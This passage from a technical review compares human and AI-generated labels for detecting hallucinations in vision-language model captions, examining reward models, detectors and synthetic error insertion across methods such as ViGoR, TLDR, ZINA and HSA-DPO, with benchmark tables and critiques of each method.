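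Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. On POPE, LLaVA's average F1 rose from 67.8 to 83.8. A model that always answers "yes" gets about the original score, so much of the gain came from learning to answer "no". ViGoR's training set contained only captions, so the improvement transferred to a different task.

Yan and colleagues also compared ViGoR with LLaVA-RLHF. On POPE, LLaVA-RLHF had an F1 of 78.2, or 82.7 with additional question-answering data. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA scored 1.3, LLaVA-RLHF without extra fine-tuning data scored 1.4, and ViGoR scored 1.6. These differences are small for a 96-question test. The two methods use different labels and training methods, and only ViGoR uses a detector, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

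### Sentence labels against whole-caption labels

One experiment tests the value of fine-grained labels more directly. Yan and colleagues trained another reward model on one label per caption, negative if any sentence contained an error. They compared the resulting captioning models on MME, a set of yes/no questions about objects, counts, colors, positions, text and other topics.

| Reward model | MME score |
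|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 960.1 |
| Whole-caption labels | 1027.4 |
| Sentence labels | 1309.3 |

Sentence labels raised the score by 349 points, and whole-caption labels raised it by 67. This gap probably overstates the effect of label detail, because the sentence-label score, 1309.3, is also the score the paper gives for the complete ViGoR system. If the sentence-label result includes the detector score and the whole-caption result doesn't, part of the difference comes from the detector.

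The whole-caption labels were also a weak alternative. Suppose a caption has six sentences and each has a 25% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, 82% of captions get a negative label. For 38% of photographs, all five captions would be negative, so the labels couldn't be used to rank them. A comparison like those in LLaVA-RLHF can still distinguish a caption with one error from a caption with four. The experiment therefore supports sentence labels over a pass/fail label for the whole caption, but it doesn't test sentence labels against human rankings.

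### Do the labels fit only one model?

Yan and colleagues warn that their human labels are specific to the model and training stage that produced the captions. A model that makes different mistakes might need new labels, at further cost. ViGoR already had a slight mismatch of this kind. Annotators labeled captions from a LLaVA already trained on the detector score, while the captions in the final selection came from the original LLaVA. Training on the detector score had presumably removed many invented objects from the labeled captions, so annotators would have seen fewer of these than the reward model later had to judge.

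M-HalDetect's reward model gives some reason for optimism, since it helped select better descriptions from two models whose outputs it wasn't trained on. But those two models and the one whose outputs it was trained on all date from 2023 and made many obvious mistakes, so newer captioning models are a harder test.

For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences. Most came from captions by ten models, and the rest came from text paired with AI-generated images. They then prompted various vision-language models to score each sentence's accuracy from 0 to 100. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

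| Captions from | Sentences with an error | Llama-4 (400B) as detector | GPT-5 as detector | Gemini-3-Pro as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 81.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 80.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 81.3 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 14.8% | 64.7 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 71.9 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 65.1 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 53.0 | 60.4 | 54.2 |

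Detectors did much worse on captions from stronger models. The mistakes that these models still make tend to involve small details that detectors also miss. A low error rate alone doesn't explain the drop, because CogVLM and GPT-4o make errors about equally often, yet GPT-5 finds CogVLM's errors far more easily.

These detectors had no training on human labels, so the results don't directly test whether ViGoR's reward model would fail on newer captions. But they do show that an older set of human labels can be a poor guide for choosing a labeler. Gemma-3 (27B) scored 81.7 on M-HalDetect and Llama-4 (109B) scored 82.8, so a developer might pick the smaller model. On ShareGPT's captions, they scored 67.6 and 80.8.

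People also find the newer errors harder to label. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the dataset, reports agreement among annotators as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 overall, 0.40 for CogVLM's captions and only 0.22 for GPT-4o's. The researchers settled the conflicting labels themselves, and in a later check of 539 sentences in HalDec-Bench they judged 97% of the labels correct. A 3% rate of labeling errors matters little when a quarter of a model's sentences contain errors. But only 7.6% of Gemini-3-Pro's sentences do, so mislabeled sentences could make up a large part of those marked wrong, and even a perfect detector would then score well below 100.

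*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning with a training result. The researchers trained a reward model without human preference labels, teaching it to score web captions above altered copies. They then retrained it on outputs from the model they wanted to improve, labeled by an automatic verifier. This reduced hallucination by 5.1 CHAIR points but lowered the reward model's scores on every general benchmark for reward models. Labels on a model's own outputs seem to have been more useful for improving it than a better general judge, though a drop in CHAIR can also come from mentioning fewer objects.

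A model's outputs change as it trains, so labels can go out of date even within one project. Yan and colleagues generated all their captions before fine-tuning and suggested that generating new ones during training might work better. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes such a method. A trained classifier picks better and worse responses from the model's own outputs, the developer trains the model on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. If the classifier stays fixed, the model's mistakes may become less like those in the classifier's training data with each cycle.

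### Errors that detectors share

Detectors share some weaknesses, which would cause systematic errors in a large AI-labeled set. In HalDec-Bench, detectors were worst at identifying wrong counts and wrong directions, such as a bird described as facing left when it faces right. A filter based on their scores would remove invented objects more reliably than wrong counts, such as "three cups" when there are two.

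Detectors also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, even though they received each sentence alone, with no information about its position. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences resemble the general summaries common in training data. Some preference for first sentences is reasonable because they contain fewer errors, but the detectors also overrated the ones that were wrong. Keeping only the highest-scoring sentences would probably fill a training set with general openings, much as M-HalDetect's binary model favored remarks about atmosphere.

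Models are also worse at detecting their own mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro scored at least 75.8 on every other model's captions in the table and 54.2 on its own. GPT-4o scored 58.2 on its own captions and gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than Llama-4's wrong sentences. This is a concern for ViGoR because its reward model started from the same weights as the model that wrote the annotated captions. Training on human labels for those captions could plausibly fix this, since the labels mark mistakes the model would otherwise miss, but Yan and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

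Combining detectors helps somewhat. Averaging the scores of Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini raised the result on GPT-4o's captions to 73.9, from 69.7 for the better detector alone. The same combination reached only 57.9 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Showing a detector the caption's earlier sentences, as ViGoR does, had no clear benefit.

Sentence scores are much more dependable than marks on individual words. When Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark the error, only 24.2% of the spans marked by the best model, Llama-4 (400B), overlapped enough with the human marks. A developer who needs word-level labels can't assume that a model that labels sentences well will also label words well.

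Even a mediocre detector can clean a dataset if the developer discards most of the data. Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 (109B) scored highest, and the share with errors fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. In a larger trial, they had Qwen-2 write 5 million captions and used Qwen3-VL's scores to keep about 1 million. They then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the captions they kept. When CLIP searched COCO for the image that fits a caption, the right image was among its top five 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% after training on randomly chosen captions. Filtering improved three of the four retrieval results and lowered the fourth from 93.6% to 93.0%. They used the human labels only to show that such filtering works, not to train the models that did the scoring.

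### MM-RLHF: a larger anchor and a newer reward model

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained its reward model on far more human judgments. It used about 30,000 prompts, selected from 10 million, covering photographs, charts, mathematics, video and safety. Strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking the responses and writing down their reasons, which produced over 120,000 preference pairs. The 9,575 prompts that called for a long answer about an image took more than eight minutes each on average, or at least 1,280 hours in total.

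The reward model first writes a critique of a response and then uses the critique to score the response. The annotators' reasons were accurate but brief, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them into critiques for training and told it not to add new claims. They tested the reward model on 170 pairs from their own dataset. Under the stricter measure in the table, a prompt counts as correct only if the model orders every pair of that prompt's responses correctly.

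| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Prompts with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 74% | 50% |
| Trained without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Given human critiques when scoring | 93% | 87% |

Human labels were more useful when they included written reasons, and the last row suggests that most of the remaining errors come from poor critiques. LLaVA-RLHF's human-written facts help in a similar way, by giving the reward model some of the information it would otherwise have to extract from the image.

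The trained model did not keep its advantage over GPT-4o on other data. On the hallucination part of an outside benchmark for reward models, it scored 50.5, up from 20.1 for the model it started from, but GPT-4o scored 67.6 and Gemini-1.5-Pro 72.5. Zhang and colleagues describe their model as comparable to closed systems, which is true on their own test but overstates how well it handles hallucination. Yan and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which a reward model does best on data like its own anchor.

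In the main experiment, the reward model did not label anything new. It adjusted how strongly each human-labeled pair influenced DPO, through the constant β:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big), \qquad \delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$$

Here β₀ is 0.1, *w* sets the largest possible increase, and *k* controls how quickly β rises with the difference between the two scores. With *w* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, for example, a difference of 2 raises β from 0.1 to 0.143. At the start of training, the size of an update is proportional to β, so this pair would count 43% more than one with equal scores. Zhang and colleagues don't let β fall below β₀, so if the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the pair keeps its basic weight and the human label still determines which response the model is trained to prefer. An error by ViGoR's reward model can do more harm because it can put a wrong caption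 into the training set.

The effect on hallucination was modest given the amount of human work. In LLaVA-OneVision (7B), CHAIR_i fell from 8.5% to 7.7% and CHAIR_s from 44.0% to 41.7%. The share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5% (37 of 96), although the average grade rose from 3.22 to 4.08. Conversation improved more, as expected from a dataset that also rewards helpfulness.

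Zhang and colleagues tried using reward models to label new data. They generated eight responses to each prompt with LLaVA-OneVision, then used different reward models to rank the responses and form preference pairs. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but all of them fell far short of training on the human-labeled pairs. The researchers give two reasons. Reward models trained on earlier datasets, including LLaVA-RLHF's, gave poor guidance on charts and mathematics because those datasets contained mostly photographs and everyday conversation. On some hard questions, all eight responses were also wrong, so there was no good one to select.

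The human-labeled pairs contained responses from much stronger models, so some of their advantage may have come from better answers to learn from rather than better labels. To separate the two effects, annotators would have to rank the same eight responses that the reward models ranked.

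## Inserting known errors into human-checked text

A developer can insert errors into a correct caption instead of using a reward model or detector to find errors that a captioning model has made. A program or a language model changes some of the words, and comparing the two versions shows which words are wrong.

For the kitchen photograph, the correct caption might be "A gray cat sits beside a blue kettle. Two cups stand to the right of the kettle." If a model changes "blue" to "red", the developer labels "red" as a hallucination and every other word as accurate. The original and altered captions also form a preference pair that differs in one word, similar to the pairs in RLHF-V. Nobody has to look at the photograph again, and the model can make many altered captions from one checked caption.

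The labels are right only if the starting caption is true and the new words are false. Suppose the caption says "Three cups" when there are two, and the human checker missed the mistake. Every edited copy that keeps "Three" then has a wrong count labeled as accurate. If the model changes "Three" to "Two", the correct number is labeled a hallucination, and the preference pair favors the wrong one. Even when the starting caption is correct, the new words can also be true. If the blue kettle is made of steel, changing "a blue kettle" to "a steel kettle" leaves the caption true, but "steel" is still labeled a hallucination.

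### Pre-training on corrupted grounding data

Whitehead and colleagues used inserted errors to reduce the number of human labels a detector needs. They started from grounding data, which links phrases in a text to the parts of an image they describe, such as "a blue kettle" to a box around the kettle. Their source, Grounded Visual Chat, has 449,144 linked phrases in about 122,000 responses about COCO photographs.

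No person had checked these responses. GPT-4 wrote them and also linked the phrases to the images, so pre-training treats any mistake GPT-4 made as accurate text. Human judgment enters later, when the detector trains on labels from M-HalDetect. A program creates the errors in four steps:

1. It hides the linked phrases in a response. It leaves about 5% of the responses unchanged.
2. T5-Base, a small language model, proposes a replacement for each hidden phrase from the surrounding text. It does not see the image, and the program stops it from reusing the original words.
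3. The program inserts 75% to 100% of the replacements and restores the original phrases everywhere else.
4. It labels the replacements as hallucinated. For about half of the sentences that contain one, it labels the whole sentence as hallucinated.

The last step deliberately adds wrong labels, because linked phrases are mostly short noun phrases and hallucinated words would otherwise be rare. In "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle", the detector would learn about half the time to flag the cat too.

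Many of the other labels are also doubtful. The researchers examined 50 samples and found that only 66% of the inserted phrases were real hallucinations. Another 10% meant the same as the original, 18% were less specific, and 6% were nonsense or had other faults. The less specific phrases could do the most harm. If T5 replaces "a blue kettle" with "an object", the detector learns to flag a vague but true statement.

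The researchers pre-trained four versions of LLaVA on this data and fine-tuned them on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 human-labeled descriptions. The table gives F1, averaged over hallucinated and accurate spans, without and with pre-training. A predicted span counts as correct if its overlap with the human-marked span is at least half of the text the two cover together.

| Base model | 500 descriptions | 1,000 descriptions | 10,000 descriptions |
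|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 18.0 → 25.3 | 18.6 → 23.4 | 31.5 → 31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 22.8 → 26.6 | 21.0 → 25.9 | 30.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 23.8 → 26.5 | 24.1 → 27.3 | 30.0 → 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 21.8 → 25.2 | 19.4 → 26.2 | 29.6 → 30.4 |

With 500 human-labeled descriptions, pre-training added 7 points to the score of the model that started lowest and about 3 to 4 points to the other three. With 10,000 descriptions, no model gained more than 1 point. In all four models, pre-training followed by 500 human-labeled descriptions beat 1,000 without pre-training, but scored far below training on 10,000. Without pre-training, two models scored about 2 points lower when the human labels doubled from 500 to 1,000, so differences of that size may be noise.

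The order of training mattered a great deal. When the corrupted data was mixed with the human labels instead of used first, LLaVA-1.6 (13B) scored 11.8 with 500 descriptions and 19.1 with 10,000, compared with 18.0 and 31.5 for human labels alone. Training on the human labels last probably corrects some of what the detector learned from the wrong labels in the corrupted data.

In another test, replacing random stretches of text instead of phrases linked to the image lowered scores at every amount of human data. With 10,000 descriptions, this kind of pre-training was worse than no pre-training. A random stretch often contains nothing that a person could check against the image. If "stand to the right of" becomes "can be seen near", the sentence is still true, but the new words get the hallucination label. A linked phrase names something visible, so replacing it usually creates an error that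 the detector can identify from the image.

The researchers also tried filling the linked phrases with random words, which hurt the detector mainly when there were few human labels. A detector can tell that "a cat sits beside a Thursday" is wrong from the text alone, so it learns little about comparing text with images.

### TLDR: changing one detail at a time

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) relied more on human work for the starting text in *TLDR*. They used about 1.2 million question-and-answer pairs from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people had annotated, and 14,639 long captions that people had written for the DOCCI dataset. They also created 94,684 more captions by having the language model Llama-3.1-70B merge the answers about each Visual Genome photograph, an average of 16, into a paragraph.

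A model therefore wrote 87% of the starting captions by merging human answers into paragraphs. Fu and colleagues treat all the starting text as human-written and label every word accurate, but merging can introduce errors. If one answer counts two cups on the table and another describes a white cup on a shelf, the merged paragraph might mention "two white cups".

Llama then made small changes of eight kinds. It changed positions, attributes, objects, counts, small background details or written text, swapped attributes between objects, or added a statement that contradicts the caption. A second prompt filtered out paraphrases and the wrong kinds of change. This left about 658,000 altered captions and 1.2 million wrong answers. Position changes were the rarest because they are hard to write and many captions mention no positions.

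Llama never saw the images, so some of the errors it inserted may be true of the image or easy to detect without it. One example changes "A soldier" to "A soldier has no sword in hand", which is true of most photographs of soldiers. Another changes two yellow cats into two blue ones, which a detector could flag without using the image. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model working only from text often writes errors that are physically implausible or easy to guess.

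The TLDR reward model gives every token a probability of being correct. Fu's team trained one version from PaliGemma (3B) and another from Llama-3.2-Vision (11B), then tested both on altered DOCCI captions. Their token accuracy was 98.6% and 98.9%, respectively, but over 95% of the tokens were correct. GPT-4o scored 95.5%, about what a model would get by flagging nothing. Average precision on the wrong tokens, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, is more informative. It was 41.3 for the PaliGemma version, 45.7 for the Llama version, and 19.7 for GPT-4o.

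Word-level labels did little to improve judgments of whole responses. The two TLDR models classified 83.1% and 88.2% of responses correctly, compared with 81.1% and 86.7% for the same base models trained on one label per response. On changed positions, the PaliGemma version of TLDR scored 60.2%, compared with 74.1% for the PaliGemma model trained on whole-response labels. The main benefit of word-level labels is showing a person or another model where to look for errors.

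#### The evidence on natural errors

Those results all come from inserted errors. To measure performance on natural errors, three people checked the model's marks on 100 samples of captions by three other models. They found sentence-level false-negative rates of 8.7% to 10.5%, but the paper reports no false-positive rate.

TLDR seems to have missed most of GPT-4o's real errors. It flagged 0.23% of the sentences in GPT-4o's captions of 800 images. In HalDec-Bench (Saito et al.), human annotators found errors in 6.5% of the sentences by GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, which is about 28 times that rate. The images and prompts differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

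The errors the detector does flag are often worth correcting. It flagged 25 of 800 captions written by GPT-4V, and GPT-4V was then asked to correct them. When the suspect words were pointed out, GPT-4V changed 21 captions, and people judged 12 better, 7 about the same and 2 worse. When GPT-4V was told only to correct the caption, it changed 15, and 2 improved.

#### How TLDR sped up annotation

Fu's team also measured whether TLDR's marks help people correct captions. Three annotators timed themselves fixing machine-written captions from PixelProse, a large public dataset. Each worked on two different sets of captions, one with TLDR's marks and one with only the verdict of a whole-response reward model.

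| Annotator | Whole-response verdict | TLDR's marks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 101.7 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| B | 109.1 seconds | 32.9 seconds |
| C | 121.3 seconds | 34.4 seconds |
| Average | 110.7 seconds | 32.8 seconds |

The claim of a threefold speedup comes from this. The annotators later checked each other's corrections, but the researchers did not compare the quality of the two sets. Some of the saved time may come from annotators skipping text that TLDR left unmarked, since machine drafts can influence what they notice. If the kitchen caption arrives with only "red" marked, an annotator can fix the color in a few seconds without counting the cups. A fair test would count the errors left in both sets.

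#### A captioning model as a by-product

Training TLDR also changes the vision-language model it is built on. Fu's team restored the original text-writing layer and kept only a quarter of the changes training had made to the other weights. Llama-3.2-Vision's score on a counting test rose from 55.0 to 67.5, and PaliGemma's rose from 69.2 to 71.7. When they kept all of the changes, PaliGemma's counting score fell to 12.5 and its score on spatial relations fell from 78.3 to 2.1.

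The share of PaliGemma's captions with a hallucination also fell, from 17.5% to 4.0%, but this was measured with TLDR itself. A model trained on the same inserted errors as TLDR is likely to avoid the mistakes that TLDR can detect, so this result can't show how many other mistakes remain. The counting scores are better evidence because they come from a separate test.

### VisionHall and ZINA

In *ZINA* (CVPR 2026), Wada, Matsuda and colleagues inserted errors only into captions that people had checked. They first collected 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, generated by twelve models ranging from GPT-4o to older captioning systems such as BLIP-2. Then 211 crowd workers marked the wrong words and sorted the errors into six types. The descriptions the workers judged free of errors became the starting text for 20,000 synthetic samples. The full dataset is called VisionHall, and ZINA is the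 detector trained on it.

Inserting errors into model-written captions instead of human-written ones has the advantage that both the accurate words and the errors appear in the kind of prose the detector will later judge. However, some captions may pass the human check only because the annotators missed every error. If 60 of 100 captions contain errors and the annotators miss every error in 10 of those, 50 captions pass, and a fifth of them still contain an error that the synthetic data will label as accurate.

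#### Errors that depend on other errors

When a captioning model makes one mistake, others often follow. If it invents a bowl, it may also describe the bowl's color and position. Earlier methods for inserting errors treated each error as independent. Wada's team had OpenAI's o3-mini record which errors depend on which.

Suppose the checked caption reads "Two cups stand to the right of the kettle. The cups are white." If o3-mini changes "cups" to "bowls" in the first sentence, it has to make the same change in the second and record that the second change depends on the first. It might also change "white" to "green", and this error would depend on the change to "bowls". These form a graph in which each error is a node and each dependency is an arrow. A second prompt has o3-mini check the output against a list of rules, such as not replacing a word with a synonym.

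A program then removes any loops from the graph, so that no error depends on itself through a chain of others. To get more samples from each caption, it picks errors at random and undoes them, along with every error that depends on them. Undoing the first "bowls" therefore also changes the second back to "cups." Without the graph, the program might produce "Two cups stand to the right of the kettle. The bowls are white," which a detector could flag as inconsistent from the text alone.

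The graphs are quite sparse. The supplement to *ZINA* (2025) lists 130,968 errors in what appear to be 108,918 connected groups, or 1.2 errors per group. If so, at least 66% of the inserted errors are not connected to any other error. The researchers tested different ways of removing nodes, and their chosen method scored 45.15, compared with 42.90 when they removed fewer nodes and 37.92 when they removed those with few connections. They did not test errors inserted without a graph, so it is unclear how much the dependencies helped.

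#### How the inserted errors differ from the real ones

VisionHall allows a direct comparison, because people labeled real errors with the same six types that o3-mini used.

| Type | Share of real errors | Share of inserted errors | Average length, real (words) | Average length, inserted (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 37.4% | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 15.8% | 1.32 | 1.01 |
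| Number | 10.5% | 15.4% | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Relation | 9.1% | 13.1% | 1.78 | 1.25 |
| Named person, place or thing | 4.6% | 10.4% | 2.99 | 1.77 |
| Text in the image | 3.2% | 7.8% | 1.79 | 1.50 |

Attributes make up only half as large a share of the inserted errors as of the real ones, while wrong names and misread text make up more than twice as large a share, though Wada and colleagues describe the two distributions as similar. The researchers chose this mix deliberately to get enough examples of the rare types. As a result, the detector is trained on relatively few wrong colors and materials, which are among the most common real mistakes. Attributes are the largest error category in GPT-4o's captions in VisionHall, at 34.7%, and for many of the captioning models in HalDec-Bench.

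The prompt for o3-mini forbids adding words, so every inserted error replaces something already in the caption. o3-mini can change a cup to a bowl, but it can't add "with a spoon in front of them". Captioning models do add objects like this, and a detector trained only on replacements would have no examples of them to learn from. The shares don't reflect this difference.

#### What ZINA's score measures

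ZINA uses two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model. One lists the wrong words and the type of each error, and a program puts tags around those words in the caption. The other reviews each tag in context and suggests a correction. Because the program copies the text, neither model can change the caption by accident.

On 400 human-labeled descriptions, ZINA's detection F1 was 45.15, compared with 29.37 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and it also had to do the whole task in one step without any training on VisionHall. Results for the same base model give a better idea of what helped:

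| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Untrained | Trained on VisionHall |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 21.31 | 21.91 |
| Two steps | 35.21 | 45.15 |

Splitting the task into two steps added 14 points before any training. Training then added another 10 points to the two-step version but almost nothing to the one-step version. VisionHall contains both human-labeled and synthetic samples, and the researchers report no result for the synthetic ones alone, so the 10-point gain can't be attributed to inserted errors.

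ZINA's prompt also includes worked examples. F1 was 43.25 with one example, 44.21 with two and 45.15 with three. The researchers call this effect substantial, but a 1.9-point gain is small for single runs on 400 samples. A trained model has probably already learned most of what the examples show.

ZINA also did well on MHaluBench, an older benchmark. Its F1 for labeling segments of captions and answers was 85.8, compared with 81.7 for a GPT-based system that uses outside tools. This task is easier because the detector only has to classify each segment, not find the exact words.

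#### The cost of reference captions

ZINA also receives a human-written reference caption for every VisionHall image. These captions average 144 words and cover nearly everything in the picture. Wada and colleagues included them because they doubted that a hallucination detector could work reliably from the image alone, and because object detectors and text readers also make mistakes.

GPT-4o scored 27.02 without seeing the images, only 2 points below its score with them. Much of the task is therefore comparing a text with its reference, and the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would do with only a photograph.

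The need for human-written references limits how far a developer can scale the method. One reference can serve many captions of the same image, so ZINA could label 50 outputs for each photograph in VisionHall without anyone writing more references. But 100,000 new photographs would need 100,000 new references, or about 14 million words. Fu and colleagues note that correcting an existing caption is easier and cheaper than writing a long one from scratch, so writing these references would be harder than the labeling it replaces. A developer could have a model write them, but the method would then treat that model's errors as facts.

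### Natural errors are harder to find

The best evidence on how inserted errors differ from natural ones comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the same detectors on both. Annotators corrected Gemini-3-Pro's long captions, and the researchers sent back any batch that was less than 97% accurate. Gemini-3-Flash then inserted errors into the corrected captions.

To keep the errors from being too obvious, the researchers had GPT-5.2 look for them without seeing the image and removed the ones it caught. Gemini-3-Flash used this feedback to write the next round of errors. After two rounds, GPT-5.2's F1 for detecting the errors with the image had fallen from 0.63 to 0.43, and a third round made no difference. These errors were harder to detect than those produced by TLDR's method.

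They were still far easier than natural errors. Gemini-3-Pro had a token-level F1 of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, though in the second case it was judging its own captions. GPT-5.4, which had not written any of them, scored 0.45 and 0.07. Recall by error type shows that the mix of errors is not the main reason:

| Error type | GPT-5.4, inserted | GPT-5.4, real | Qwen3.5-397B, inserted | Qwen3.5-397B, real |
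|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Color | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Object category | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Spatial relation | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Text in the image | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

GPT-5.4 found 70% of the words with inserted color errors but only 7% of the words with real color errors. Adding more attribute errors to VisionHall would therefore not be enough to make its synthetic samples realistic.

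A likely explanation is that captioning models make mistakes where an image is hard to read, and detectors have trouble there too. An inserted error can appear anywhere. If the kettle is plainly blue, almost any detector will notice that "red" is wrong. A captioning model is more likely to write "red" on its own when the kettle is in shadow or reflects something red, and the shadow or reflection could fool the detector too. Expectations can also mislead both models. One caption of a Mac screenshot mentioned a Safari icon that wasn't there, and most detectors missed the error, presumably because the icon is usually there.

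Inserted errors can still help a developer choose a detector. The models ranked similarly on inserted and natural errors, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. But scores on inserted errors greatly overestimate how many natural errors a detector will catch.

The closest comparison for training comes from video. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on either human-labeled captions or captions with inserted errors. It tested the resulting models on 500 human-labeled captions using F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. With 500 training examples, the model scored 55.6 when trained on human labels and 42.5 when trained on inserted errors. Training on inserted errors required about 5,000 examples to reach 55.8.

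One human-labeled caption was therefore about as useful for training as ten synthetic ones. Ten synthetic captions would almost certainly cost less than one human-labeled caption at the roughly 15 yuan per caption that Wang's team paid for longer texts. Some of the advantage of human labels may come from the source of the captions, since the same two models wrote the human-labeled training captions and the test captions. The synthetic captions were made from a different model's captions, which a program had selected for similarity to the videos and no person had checked.

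Nakada and colleagues conclude that large amounts of synthetic data can outperform human labeling, but they compared it only with a small human-labeled set. They had 1,167 labeled captions and set aside 500 for testing, so they couldn't measure how well training on 5,000 human labels would work. Their best detector, trained on inserted errors, found only 34% of the hallucinated words.

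## HSA-DPO: a small labeled set made by AI, and a 2026 recheck of its data

GPT-4 and GPT-4V wrote the small labeled set for HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO), because Xiao and colleagues wanted labels on individual sentences without paying people to write them. The project still used annotations that people had made of the photographs years earlier for Visual Genome, and the researchers labeled a test set by hand.

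### How GPT-4 and GPT-4V labeled the responses

The vision-language model that the team wanted to improve wrote 6,000 responses, of which 5,000 described Visual Genome photographs and 1,000 answered questions that require reasoning about an image. GPT-4 judged the descriptions using only Visual Genome's annotations, which give a short phrase, position and size for each region of a photograph. Xiao and colleagues considered the annotations a more accurate basis for labels than the image itself. GPT-4V judged the reasoning answers using the photographs.

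For each sentence with an error, the labeler named the type (object, attribute or relation), explained what was wrong, and rated the severity from 1 to 3. A 1 is a minor error, such as a slightly wrong color. A 2 is a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable. A 3 changes the reader's understanding of the scene, as an invented central object would. In the kitchen caption, "red" might get a 1 and the spoon a 2.

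The labels cost less than $600, or about 10 cents per response. For 16,000 data points, Xiao and colleagues estimate $4,800 for human labeling, $1,600 for GPT-4V and $600 for their own pipeline. The human estimate is 30 cents per data point, which is what Sun and colleagues paid for one choice between two whole responses. Having people label each sentence and give reasons would cost more, so the saving is probably larger than Xiao and colleagues estimate.

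Labeling instructions can cause errors in AI labels, just as they did in M-HalDetect. The prompt for descriptions told GPT-4 to tag a sentence as wrong only when very confident. The prompt for reasoning answers told GPT-4V to tag at most three sentences, so if an answer had four wrong sentences, at least one entered the set as accurate. Both instructions make missed errors more likely, while gaps in the Visual Genome annotations can lead to accurate sentences being tagged as wrong.

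GPT-4V can also misread a photograph. *VLFeedback* (2024), which describes a larger dataset labeled by GPT-4V, gives an example in which a response correctly mentioned a clock with a white frame. Every human annotator agreed that the clock was there, but GPT-4V heavily penalized the response for inventing it. Several annotators might disagree about such a case, which would show that the label is doubtful, but a single model gives only one answer and may repeat the mistake on similar images.

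The main paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The best evidence of the labels' quality comes from the detector trained on them.

### A detector that beat GPT-4V

The detector is InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open model with 40 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to write the hallucination type, severity and reasons for each sentence. They tested it on MFHaluBench, their hand-labeled set of 150 text segments about 54 images. The published percentages imply that 81 segments were hallucinated and 69 were accurate, which is enough to calculate the detector's specificity.

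| Labeler | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, two examples in the prompt | 59.7% | 98.7% | 22% | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B), two examples in the prompt | 55.5% | 100% | 6% | 71.4 |
| Trained detector | 87.8% | 88.8% | 86% | 88.2 |

GPT-4V wrongly flagged 54 of the 69 accurate segments. Flagging every segment would give an F1 of 70.1, so GPT-4V's 74.4 is a weak baseline. The detector could outperform GPT-4V, which labeled some of its training data, because most of the labels came from GPT-4, which could consult human annotations. GPT-4V had only the image in this test.

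The mix of training examples also affected how readily the detector flagged a segment. With equal numbers of hallucinated and accurate examples, recall was 90.1% and precision 83.0%. With 1.4 accurate examples for every hallucinated one, recall fell to 79.0% and precision rose to 91.4%. The researchers chose the final ratio, 1.2, and the base model by their scores on the same 150 segments, so the F1 of 88.2 is probably a little too high. On MHaluBench segments, which another team had labeled, the detector's average F1 over the two classes was 85.2. GPT-4V scored 78.0 with two examples and 81.7 with outside tools.

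The detector was much better at finding errors than at classifying them by type. The next table shows how many errors each labeler classified correctly, with counts calculated from the percentages in the preprint's appendix.

| Type | Errors in the test | Correct type, detector | Correct type, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 37 | 19 |
| Attribute | 22 | 7 | 12 |
| Relation | 19 | 9 | 15 |

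The detector flagged 72 of the 81 errors but gave only 53 the correct type. It did worse than GPT-4V on attributes and relations, although GPT-4V flagged nearly everything. The counts are small, but the detector appears to have often labeled wrong attributes and relations as wrong objects.

### From marked errors to preference pairs

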